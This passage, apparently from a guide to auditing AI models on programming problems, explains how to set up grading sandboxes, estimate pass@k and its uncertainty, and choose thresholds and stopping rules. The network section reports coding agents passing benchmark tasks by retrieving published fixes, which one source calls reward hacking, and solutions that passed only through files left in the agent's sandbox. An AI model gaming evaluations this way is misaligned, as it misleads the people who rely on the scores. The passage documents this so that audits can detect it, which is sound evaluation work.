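|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Right output on every test, within the limits | 12 | Only if close to a limit |
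| Wrong answer | Finished, but with wrong output on some test | 5 | No |
| Time limit | Still running at the limit | 3 | Only if close to the limit |
| Memory limit | Needed more memory than allowed | 0 | Only if close to the limit |
| Crash | Stopped with an error, or didn't compile | 0 | Only if the setup may be the cause |
| Infrastructure error | The sandbox or grading program failed | 0 | Yes |

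Running a program again means running the saved copy. Asking the model for a new program would be a selective retry.

A program can fail in several ways, for example by giving a wrong answer on one test and running out of time on another. Li and colleagues assign each failed run one main label, and crashes and exceeded limits take priority over wrong answers. Even so, 61.2% of GPT-5.2's failures were wrong answers, while 6.4% were time-outs, 1.5% crashes and almost none memory failures. Most of the rest broke the rules for querying the judge. Three time-outs in eight failures is a high share by comparison, which the one very large test explains.

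A candidate that exceeds its own memory limit fails, but if the host runs out of memory because other jobs are running, that is an infrastructure error. The operating system may kill the candidate in both cases, so the grading program should record which limit the run hit.

The setup can also cause crashes. In 13 of the runs Dan and colleagues used to compare harnesses, the agent rebuilt a component with one version of Node (software that runs JavaScript), and the grading program then crashed because it used a different one. They counted all 13 as failures. In an audit of one problem, where each result counts for much more, it would be better to fix the mismatch and repeat the runs.

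Borderline times need a rule fixed in advance. Suppose a program finishes within the limit on half its runs. If the auditor reruns it after each time-out, up to twice, it has an 87.5% chance of passing. A fairer rule is to use the median time of three runs for every candidate whose time is within about 20% of the limit, including those that passed.

People running a benchmark can leave out a task whose environment won't work, but someone auditing a single problem has to repair the environment. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble.

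### Memory limits and machine load

In February 2026, Anthropic measured a 6-point effect of resource limits on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. The effect had two causes. The strictest of the six settings limited each task to exactly its recommended memory and processor capacity.

Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under the strictest resource limit, 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no cap. Tripling the resources changed the success rate by no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap then reduced errors by only 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4. The extra memory let the agent use approaches that are impossible under a tight limit, such as running heavy tests.

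The crashed runs were therefore worse than average, so leaving them out or replacing only them with new attempts makes the score too high. When an agent keeps hitting the memory limit, the remedy is to raise the limit and rerun all twenty attempts, as with a token limit that is too low.

Anthropic advises guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and having the sandbox kill it only at a higher limit. If the two are equal, a momentary spike in memory use can end a run that would have succeeded. The gap should be wide enough to absorb such spikes but narrow enough that scores at the guaranteed amount and at the limit differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met both conditions.

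The effect is smaller on less demanding tasks. Anthropic also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect is probably even smaller for short programs like the meeting-room candidates.

Chance can change a score by as much as a tight memory limit does. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. Averaging over more attempts reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of the memory limit, which applies to every attempt.

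Load on the machine causes similar trouble. Dan and colleagues narrowed the grading scripts that ran a whole project's tests, which removed out-of-memory failures and timeouts on Go tasks. For a small audit, the easiest precaution is to run only a few candidates at once.

The auditor can't control the load on the model's own servers. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, though they didn't measure the effect. The cause is probably that replies arrive more slowly at busy times. They suggest running at several times and on several days, but this conflicts with collecting all attempts quickly in case the company changes the model. Spreading the attempts over two or three days seems a reasonable compromise for agents with a tight time limit. It is hardly necessary for single replies without such a limit.

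### Closing the network

Closing the network does not affect a candidate written in a single reply. An agent with network access, however, may be able to find the solution online, which could change what the audit measures. This is especially likely with benchmarks made from real bugs, because the project has already published the fix.

Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so it could evidently do about two thirds of them without help. The other 114 make up almost 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, a far larger effect than any that Anthropic found for memory.

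Dan and colleagues also cite a result from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the separate revision of the same benchmark. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Removing access to solutions shouldn't turn a failure into a pass, so the 15 are presumably due to luck or to repaired tasks. Luck alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, which leaves roughly 171 passes that depended on the leaks.

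Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and its own coding models, published similar measurements. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, compared scores on SWE-Bench Pro before and after sealing the projects' history and restricting the network:

| Model | Open | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

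The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Cursor's own model lost the most, so the results are hard to dismiss as marketing.

Jain also had an AI system read Opus 4.8's transcripts. The system judged that 63% of the successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks, had retrieved the fix. But closing the network lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could probably have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. That is close to the two thirds in Dan and colleagues' case. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. An auditor who finds that a model looked up the answer should rerun the problem with the network closed before concluding that the model can't solve it.

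Both teams removed the project's later history from the agent's environment. Jain blocked network access by default, except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Dan and colleagues used a stricter harness, which opens the network during task setup but allows only the connection to the model while the agent works. It also switches off web tools that run outside the sandbox, because a block inside the sandbox wouldn't stop them. With the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 had contacted code hosts. The stricter rules prevented all such contact.

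These rules suit an audit of what the model can solve without outside help. An audit of typical use could reasonably leave the network open, since students have the web, as long as the report includes that setting. Closing the network doesn't prevent the model from using solutions it memorized in training.

### Grading in a clean environment

The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the hidden tests in the same sandbox where the agent had worked, so anything the agent had changed there could affect the result. Dan and colleagues now save the agent's changes to the project as a patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the task's environment, and run the tests in that copy. They count only the result from the fresh copy.

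In a few runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, the solution passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed in the clean one because it depended on files outside the patch. This affected the results much less than closing the network did, but in an audit of 20 attempts, a single such pass raises the measured solve rate by 5 percentage points.

Leftover changes can also make correct work fail. On the original benchmark, 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change, so the grading program couldn't install the tests. Dan and colleagues fixed this by restoring those files before the tests run.

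A clean environment can't reveal a problem inside the patch, so they also inspect the patches and read the transcripts for suspicious steps. They skipped the second grading when comparing harnesses, so those scores may be slightly too high.

If an agent attempts the meeting-room problem, the auditor can copy only its final program into a new sandbox. That program then goes through the same steps as one written in a single reply.

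## Computing pass@k and its uncertainty

In the invented meeting-room audit, 12 of the 20 candidates passed, so the estimate of pass@1 is 12/20, or 0.60. Estimating pass@5, the chance that at least one of five fresh attempts passes, takes slightly more calculation. Both estimates also need an interval to show their precision.

### Counting groups of candidates

The most direct way to estimate pass@5 is to take five attempts and check whether any passes. The result is always 0 or 1, so the estimate is very noisy. Chen and colleagues reduce the noise by taking more than k attempts and looking at every possible group of k. In their tests, they took 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100.

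Twenty candidates can form 15,504 different groups of five. The eight that failed can form 56, and those are the only groups without a pass. The fraction of groups with at least one pass is therefore 1 − 56/15,504, or 0.996. In general, if c of n candidates pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With fewer than k failures, every group contains a pass and the estimate is exactly 1. In the meeting-room audit this happens from k = 9 upwards, although nine fresh attempts could of course all fail.

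The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated audits equals the true pass@k. The five attempts in any group are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^5. The expected fraction of groups in which all five fail is therefore also (1 − p)^5, even though the groups overlap.

The overlap limits how much the extra groups help. Suppose p is 0.2, so the true pass@5 is 0.67. An estimate from a single group of five has a standard deviation of 0.47. Splitting twenty attempts into four separate groups and averaging lowers this to 0.23. Using all 15,504 groups lowers it only to 0.19, because they draw on the same twenty attempts. The 0.19 figure comes from an exact formula that Milletarì and Kundu derived from the number of attempts that two randomly chosen groups share.

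For large audits, the numbers of groups become too big for ordinary computer arithmetic. With 10,000 attempts and k = 1,000, C(n, k) has more than 1,400 digits, while a standard floating-point number overflows at about 309. An auditor can avoid such numbers by multiplying the chances of drawing one failure after another:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − c − k + 1)/(n − k + 1).

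For the meeting-room audit, the probability that all five drawn candidates fail is 8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18 × 5/17 × 4/16, or 0.0036, so pass@5 is again 0.996. The script that Chen and colleagues published computes the same product from different factors, (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × … × (1 − k/n), with one factor for each passing candidate.

### Why the shortcut is too low

Putting the observed pass rate into the formula for pass@k gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which underestimates pass@k on average over many audits. For the meeting-room audit, this estimate is 1 − 0.4^5, or 0.990.

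A very small audit makes the reason visible. Suppose p is 0.5 and the auditor takes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75:

| Passes in two attempts | Probability | Estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The two methods differ only when at least one attempt passes and at least one fails. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice in one group, while the estimator uses each attempt at most once per group.

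Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. The gap narrows as n grows, so a model can appear to improve just because someone drew more samples from it.

For a single problem, the choice of formula matters less than this might suggest. If p really is 0.60, the true pass@5 is 0.990, so the shortcut is exactly right in this audit. The unbiased estimator is slightly too high, because it is right only on average. It is the better choice for averaging over many problems, where the shortcut's bias doesn't cancel out, or for comparing audits with different numbers of attempts.

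The same counting gives an estimate of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass. The twelve passing candidates can form 792 groups of five, so the estimate of pass^5 is 792/15,504, or 0.051. In general, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k).

The corresponding shortcut, (c/n)^k, gives 0.078. It is too high on average because overestimating p raises the fifth power more than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. If p is 0.60, the true pass^5 is 0.078, but the shortcut averages 0.104 over audits of twenty attempts.

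### Three intervals for p

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is calculated directly from the probability of each count. Its lower end is the value of p at which 12 or more passes out of 20 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the value at which 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For the meeting-room audit, it runs from about 0.36 to 0.81. Exact intervals contain the true p in at least 95% of audits whatever p is, and often in more, so they tend to be wide.

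The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation instead. It contains every value of p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before the audit. The usual choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 12 passes and 8 failures, this prior becomes a Beta(13, 9) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it.

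The table compares these with the interval in many textbooks, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors:

| 95% interval | 12 passes in 20 | 0 passes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.361–0.809 | 0–0.168 |
| Wilson | 0.387–0.781 | 0–0.161 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.384–0.782 | 0.001–0.161 |
| Textbook | 0.385–0.815 | 0–0 |

An auditor could use any of these intervals for a problem with 12 passes. If there are no passes, the textbook normal-theory interval shrinks to a single point at 0, which implies that the model can never solve the problem. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) warns against normal-theory intervals for this reason. With few attempts, they understate the uncertainty and can extend below 0 or above 1.

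The Wilson interval avoids these faults, but its coverage can fall well below 95% when p is close to 0. Suppose p is 0.0088. If one of twenty attempts passes, the interval starts at 0.0089 and just misses p. The interval contains p only when all twenty attempts fail, which happens about 84% of the time. An auditor who wants to claim that a problem is nearly unsolvable should therefore use the exact interval.

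The number of attempts affects the interval's width much more than the type of interval does. If 120 of 200 candidates passed, the exact interval would run from 0.53 to 0.67, less than a third as wide as the interval for 12 of 20.

Pass@k and pass^k both rise with p, so the auditor can get an interval for either one by putting the endpoints of the interval for p into its formula. For the meeting-room audit, the exact interval gives a pass@5 between 0.89 and 0.9997 and a pass^5 between 0.006 and 0.35. From these twenty attempts, the auditor can conclude that a student with five tries would very probably succeed, but can't tell whether five successes in a row would be very rare or happen about a third of the time.

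Milletarì and Kundu's formulas also give a standard error for each estimate. Replacing the unknown p with 0.60 gives 0.019 for pass@5 and 0.081 for pass^5. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would push the pass@5 interval above 1 and the pass^5 interval below 0, so for a single problem it is better to transform the interval for p.

### When no attempt passes

If all twenty candidates had failed, the estimate of pass@k would be 0 for every k up to 20, and its estimated standard error would also be 0. Milletarì and Kundu caution that neither result shows that p is 0.

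When all twenty attempts fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on p is 0.139. At that value, the probability of twenty straight failures, (1 − p)^20, is 5%, and it is lower for any larger p. This limit is below the 0.168 in the table because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, which makes sense when the lower end can only be 0.

At that limit, pass@10 is 1 − 0.861^10, or 0.78. A student who can submit ten of the model's programs to an automatic grader might therefore have a 78% chance of solving a problem that the model failed twenty times in the audit, though the true chance could also be zero.

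After n straight failures, the 95% upper limit for pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). For pass@10, this limit is 0.78 after 20 failures and 0.14 after 200, and getting it below 0.05 takes 585 failures. Perfect scores are uncertain too. If all 20 attempts pass, the 95% lower limit is 0.861 for p and 0.22 for pass^10.

A Bayesian estimate doesn't remove this uncertainty. After twenty failures, a uniform prior gives an average pass@10 of 0.32. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 0.18. With so little evidence, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so the report should include the prior along with the count.

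### The case for replacing pass@k

Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success probability. With a uniform prior, the estimate after c passes in n attempts is (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is 13/22, or 0.59, for the meeting-room audit. The same calculation gives the estimate's uncertainty, here a standard deviation of 0.10. Their method also handles more than two outcomes, so an evaluator could give refusals, badly formatted answers and wrong answers different weights.

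Their main complaint is that pass@k produces unstable rankings of models. They ran eleven models 80 times on each of four sets of math contest problems, then checked how many runs it took for the ranking to settle into its final order. On one set, the Bayesian ranking settled after 44 runs on average and the best version of pass@k after about 70. On another, they took 27 and 49 runs. On a third, even the Bayesian ranking did not reliably settle within 80 runs.

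This comparison favors the Bayesian method more than it should. The final order was the Bayesian ranking after 80 runs, and Hariri and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior this always matches the ranking by plain average pass rate. They therefore tested how quickly pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 reproduce a ranking by pass@1. The experiment is good evidence that pass@1 ranks models more steadily, but the plain average would have done as well as the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method adds an estimate of uncertainty. Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no simple formula for its variance, but Milletarì and Kundu now give exact formulas.

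It makes sense to treat two models as tied when the evidence can't separate them. In one simulation, two models had true averages of 0.608 and 0.621 over 30 questions. After 80 runs of each, the better model came out ahead only 84% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence took about 199 runs.

They also suggest using results from an earlier version of a model as the prior for a newer one. In their simulations, a few earlier runs improved the rankings when new runs were scarce, but too many earlier runs made the rankings worse once new runs accumulated. An auditor repeating an audit after a new release should be especially careful about using such a prior, because it pulls the new estimate toward the old score, and the main reason to repeat the audit is that the score may have changed.

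### What pass@k still answers

Pass@k remains the right measure when someone can try repeatedly and recognize a success, and across many problems it can reveal things that pass@1 does not. Milletarì and Kundu compared one model before and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on 507 business tasks. The average pass rate (pass@1) rose in all five groups of tasks, including from 0.48 to 0.62 in banking support. With five attempts per task, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty it had almost disappeared. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

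In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly use pass@k to measure how widely a model explores. They studied diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order. When the model starts with the words it is most certain of, pass@1 improves, but the gains from further attempts level off quickly, which pass@1 alone would not show.

On a single problem, by contrast, pass@k contains no information beyond p, since it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The auditor can also use Bayesian estimation with pass@k, since Scorio, the software library released with the paper by Hariri and colleagues, computes Bayesian intervals for pass@k and pass^k. With a uniform prior, the meeting-room results give an average pass@5 of 0.98 and a 95% interval from 0.91 to 0.9995, close to the result from the exact interval.

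### Noise between runs and differences between problems

When an audit covers several problems, the observed scores vary both because attempts at the same problem vary by chance and because the problems differ in their true values of p. If two problems both have p = 0.60 and each is attempted twenty times, their success counts will still differ by four or more about a quarter of the time.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources with a formula for the variance of an average pass rate over M problems drawn from a larger collection:

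variance = (variance of p between problems + average of p(1 − p)/n) / M.

More attempts per problem reduce only the error from run-to-run noise, while more problems also reduce the error from variation between problems. In a worked example, 20 simulated problems get 20 attempts each, and the average pass rate is 0.48. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate problems gives a standard error of 0.025. The correct figure is 0.073, almost three times as large, because the sample contains only 20 problems. Run-to-run noise alone would give a standard error of 0.020.

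The claim determines which terms matter. A teacher who audits ten assignments and wants to know how the model does on those ten can ignore the first term and reduce the remaining uncertainty with more attempts. If the teacher wants to draw conclusions about similar assignments in general, both terms matter, and more attempts at the same ten won't reduce the first. The formula also assumes that the ten are a random sample, and more attempts can't correct for a biased choice, such as picking the hardest ones.

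For a single problem, run-to-run noise is the only source of random error, and the intervals above account for it. They apply only to that problem.

Anyone averaging pass@k over several problems should compute it for each problem first. Suppose each attempt by a model succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the problems and 0.8 on the rest. Its average pass rate is 0.35. Putting that average into the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.88, but the true average is 0.75, because extra attempts add little on problems that the model solves easily.

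### Forecasting more attempts than the audit made

The estimator works only for k up to n, because a group of 100 can't be drawn from 20 candidates. If the attempts are independent, the auditor can still calculate pass@100 for one problem from the interval for p. With 12 passes in 20 attempts, pass@100 is almost exactly 1, but with only one pass, the exact interval for p runs from 0.001 to 0.249, so pass@100 could be anywhere from 0.12 to almost 1.

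Most research on forecasting deals with whole benchmarks, where large numbers of attempts at every problem would take a lot of compute. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticize the common practice of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. The points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the line can predict success rates above 100%.

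Their alternative assumes that the values of p across a benchmark follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve to the number of passes on each problem (a Beta-Binomial model) gives a forecast of pass@k for any k. They also allocate more of the attempts to problems with the fewest passes, because hard problems largely determine pass@k at high k. With 10,000 attempts spread over an entire benchmark, their forecasts were closer to the results from 10,000 attempts at every problem than those of earlier methods. The method does not cover attempts in which the model learns from earlier failures, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that a Beta curve may not fit a given benchmark.

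Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that any such forecast depends on an assumption of this kind. In the simplest case, the model attempts each problem once and half the attempts pass. The model might have p = 0.5 on every problem, which makes pass@2 0.75, or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the others, which makes pass@2 0.5. A second attempt at each problem would help distinguish these possibilities, but no number of additional problems with one attempt each could.

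Singh and Singh show that the same ambiguity exists for every n. If an evaluator records only how many problems had no passes, one pass, and so on up to n, those counts determine the average pass@k for k up to n. For larger k they generally don't, even with unlimited problems. The exceptions are cases where only one explanation fits the counts, such as when every attempt passes.

To measure the ambiguity, Singh and Singh used public results with 10,000 attempts at each problem by two Llama 3 models. They calculated what the pooled counts would look like with 16 or 64 attempts per problem, leaving out the noise from having a limited number of problems. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates after 1,000 attempts that would fit those counts. The table gives the average chance that all 1,000 attempts at a problem fail:

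| Benchmark and model | From all 10,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B model | 6.73% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.63–6.83% |
| MATH, 70B model | 3.14% | 0.003–7.55% | 3.08–3.19% |
| GSM8K, 70B model | 0.214% | 0.214–0.476% | 0.214% |
| CodeContests, 70B model | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

For the larger model on MATH, a set of math problems, the results of 16 attempts are consistent with a pass@1000 anywhere from about 92% to 99.997%. That uncertainty is tolerable for many purposes, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs to know how often the model still fails, because the highest failure rate in that range is about 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the ranges shrink almost to single values, so the theorem is less of an obstacle in these four cases than it might have been.

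Singh and Singh also tested the Beta-Binomial model on the counts from 64 attempts, using the Jeffreys prior for each problem's p. It overestimated the failure rate by about a third on one MATH set, by 43% on the other, and by 6% on CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, its estimate was about 200 times too low. The language model solved one GSM8K problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, but solved each of the others more than a fifth of the time. A smooth curve fitted mostly to easy problems probably assigns almost no probability to such a low pass rate. However, the test gave every problem the same number of attempts, so it didn't include the extra sampling of hard problems that Kazdan and colleagues recommend.

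The theorem does not apply to an audit of one problem. Singh and Singh note that if the evaluator keeps each problem's results separate, each count provides information about that problem's p, which determines pass@k for every k. The auditor therefore doesn't face an unknown mixture of easy and hard problems, but is still uncertain about p, and that uncertainty can be large. If p is 0.001, twenty attempts will all fail 98% of the time, yet pass@1000 is 0.63. The effect of false passes on the forecast also grows with k.

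Borrowing information from other problems can narrow the uncertainty. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues do this in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* for coding benchmarks with few attempts per task. It works well if the new problem resembles the others. But people usually audit a particular problem because they suspect it is unusually hard or broken, and then the borrowed information can mislead, as the GSM8K outlier shows, so it is safer to make more attempts at the problem itself.

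### Mistaking tests for attempts

In the estimator, n must be the number of independent attempts by the model. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe an error in which n is the number of tests and c is the number of tests that one program passes. In their example, one program passes 4 of 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Treating the tests as attempts gives the first program a pass@5 of 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5), or 0.976. The second gets 1.000 because its three failed tests are too few to fill a sample of five.

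Both programs are wrong and passed 40% of their tests, but the formula gives them almost perfect scores. The one with fewer tests gets the higher score. One bug can make a program fail many tests together, so the tests are not independent attempts. Even if they were, passing one test out of five wouldn't solve the problem.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated three agents making eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The faulty calculation gave average pass@5 scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct one gave 0.00 to 0.12. The size of the gap depends on how they designed the simulation. They present the error as current practice, but the only faulty code they examine is their own, so it is unclear how common the mistake is.

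A milder version is to report the share of tests passed as if it were a success rate. Jiang and colleagues also ran a coding agent once on each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. On average, its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests, but only one of the five solved its task. One patch passed 99.7% of the tests, including all 644 tests of existing behavior, but failed both tests of the requested change.

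Similarly, each slow program in the meeting-room audit fails only one test but still counts as a failed attempt, and n stays at 20 however many tests the suite contains. Readers can check someone else's audit for the error by finding the number of attempts per problem. If a report gives a pass@5 but the model tried each problem only once, the score can't have come from a correct use of the estimator.

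## Setting a threshold for calling a problem solvable

In the invented meeting-room audit, 12 of 20 candidates passed, and the exact 95% interval for p runs from 0.36 to 0.81. A teacher deciding whether to assign the problem needs a threshold to turn that interval into a yes or no. The threshold depends on what the teacher will do with the answer.

### Matching the measure to the use

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a student who hands in one program without being able to check it. If a judging website lets the student resubmit, the relevant measure is pass@k. A service that runs the model's programs unchecked and has to work every time needs pass^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends pass@k where a person can pick the best of several outputs and pass^k for agents that work without human supervision.

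The same problem can therefore be solvable by one measure and not by another. Suppose the cut-off is 0.8 and the meeting-room problem's true p is 0.60. The problem is solvable for a student with five submissions, since pass@5 is 0.99, but not for a student with one submission (0.60) or for a service that needs five correct programs in a row (0.08).

Real coding agents show similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. The gap on a single problem can be larger, because a benchmark's average includes tasks that an agent always or never solves. When p is 0.60, pass@3 is more than four times pass^3.

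Retries also take time and money. Milletarì and Kundu point out that an agent which succeeds only after several tries may be a poor choice for long tasks, even if its pass@k is high.

### What a threshold consists of

A complete threshold has a measure, a cut-off and a rule for uncertainty. "Solvable if pass@1 is at least 0.3" still needs a rule for uncertainty because an audit only estimates pass@1. The auditor could require 3 passes in 10 attempts, or the whole 95% interval for pass@1 to lie above 0.3.

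The interval rule allows a third verdict, "undecided", when the cut-off falls inside the interval. With 12 passes in 20 attempts, the meeting-room problem is solvable at a cut-off of 0.3 and undecided at 0.5. An undecided result is a reason to make more attempts if the decision is important enough to justify them.

The threshold should reflect the consequences of each kind of error. If a teacher wrongly calls a homework problem unsolvable, students can hand in the model's work and skip the practice, whereas wrongly calling it solvable leads to an unnecessary rewrite. A benchmark builder who wrongly calls a problem unsolvable may discard a good hard problem as broken.

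Rough estimates of the time needed to rewrite a problem and the harm of leaving it unchanged are enough to set a cut-off. Suppose a teacher needs 4 hours to rewrite the problem and would spend 20 hours to prevent the harm done if the model always solved it. If the harm is proportional to p, leaving the problem unchanged is as bad for the teacher as losing 20p hours, so rewriting is worthwhile when p is above 0.2. If an employer also needs 4 hours for the rewrite but would spend 100 hours to avoid a useless hiring test, the cut-off is 0.04.

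### How often a rule gives the wrong answer

Take the rule that a problem is solvable if at least 3 of 10 attempts pass. The chance of that verdict is the sum of C(10, j) p^j (1 − p)^(10 − j) for j from 3 to 10. The table gives this chance for several values of p, along with two rules that require the same share of passes from more attempts:

| Passes required | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
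|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 32% | 62% | 83% | 95% |
| 6 of 20 | 1% | 20% | 58% | 87% | 98% |
| 15 of 50 | under 0.1% | 6% | 55% | 95% | 99.9% |

Ten attempts are usually enough to distinguish a p of 0.1 from a p of 0.5. They are much less reliable when p is 0.2, since such a problem is classed as solvable under the rule about a third of the time. More attempts help in both cases, but when p is exactly 0.3, the chance of being classed as solvable stays close to 50% however many attempts are made.

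Engineers plot these probabilities as an operating characteristic curve. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military test planners, advises choosing one level of performance that should pass and a lower one that should fail. The planner then sets an acceptable risk of error at each level and works out how many tests that requires. With only one level, the two risks add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other.

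Suppose an auditor wants at most a 5% risk of calling a problem solvable when p is 0.1, and at most a 5% risk of calling it unsolvable when p is 0.5. The smallest plan that achieves this uses 13 attempts and calls the problem solvable if at least 4 pass. The risks are then 3.4% and 4.6%, respectively.

Success rates that are closer together take many more attempts to tell apart. In Truett's example, telling a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes 86 tests, with a 10% risk of error each way. The same number would tell a p of 0.1 from a p of 0.2. If the budget covers only 50 tests, the planner has to choose which error will be more likely. Allowing up to 6 failures gives a 23% chance of rejecting a system that works 90% of the time and a 10% chance of accepting one that works 80% of the time. Allowing 7 changes those risks to 12% and 19%.

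None of these figures accounts for faulty tests. If the model never solves a problem but 30% of its programs pass the tests anyway, the problem will still count as solvable under the 3-of-10 rule 62% of the time.

### Ruling a problem out

To show with 95% confidence that p is below some value, the auditor can reuse the calculation for twenty straight failures and find the smallest n for which (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05 at that value. It takes 59 straight failures to show that p is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Ten straight failures show only that it is below 26%.

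A shortcut from medicine gives nearly the same answers. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that an operation with no complications so far may still be risky. If something hasn't happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. That gives 5.1% for 59 attempts and 1.0% for 299.

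At the prices assumed earlier, 299 single replies from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $122. If one of them passes, the auditor should read that program before dropping the claim, because it may be a false pass. Even if p is 1%, a student with ten submissions has almost a 10% chance of success, so the target has to allow for retries.

### Stopping early

Under the 3-of-10 rule, the auditor can stop at the third pass or the eighth failure, since later attempts can't change the verdict. The audit then takes 5.8 attempts on average when p is 0.5 and 8.6 when p is 0.1.

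Stopping early, however, makes the share of passes a biased estimate of p. If p is 0.5 and an auditor always stops at the first pass, half of the audits end after one attempt with a score of 100%, and the average score is 69%. An auditor who wants to estimate p as well as reach a verdict should finish all ten attempts.

Auditors have to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because otherwise an auditor who expects a particular answer can keep running attempts until it appears. Suppose p is 0.1 and fewer than 3 of the first 10 attempts pass, so the auditor blames bad luck and runs another 10. Allowing a second batch raises the chance of wrongly calling the problem solvable from 7% to 14%, and a third raises it to 20%.

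Checking an ordinary 95% interval after every attempt causes the same trouble, because its 95% coverage holds only if the number of attempts was chosen in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences, series of intervals that have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true value. An evaluator can check after every attempt and stop at any point without losing that guarantee, but the intervals are wider than ordinary ones from the same number of attempts.

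Bayesian statisticians often argue that the stopping rule is irrelevant. Given the same prior, 3 passes in 10 attempts lead to the same conclusion about p whether the auditor planned ten attempts or planned to stop at the third pass. This holds as long as the count includes every attempt, so discarding an unlucky batch is still an error. The stopping rule also affects how often audits reach a wrong verdict.

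*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once the interval around the estimated success rate is narrow enough. When that estimate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider to avoid stopping before a rare success appears. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 attempts each, early stopping would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the score by 0.006 on average.

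Such savings are unlikely in an audit of one problem. Pilditch's evaluations combined results from about 200 items and stopped when a 97% interval was narrower than 0.05. For a single problem that the model solves about 60% of the time, reaching that width would take about 1,800 attempts, and reaching a width of 0.2 would take about 110.

An auditor who runs 20 agent attempts before deciding whether to pay for 180 more should write down in advance which results would justify continuing.

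### Difficulty filters for training sets

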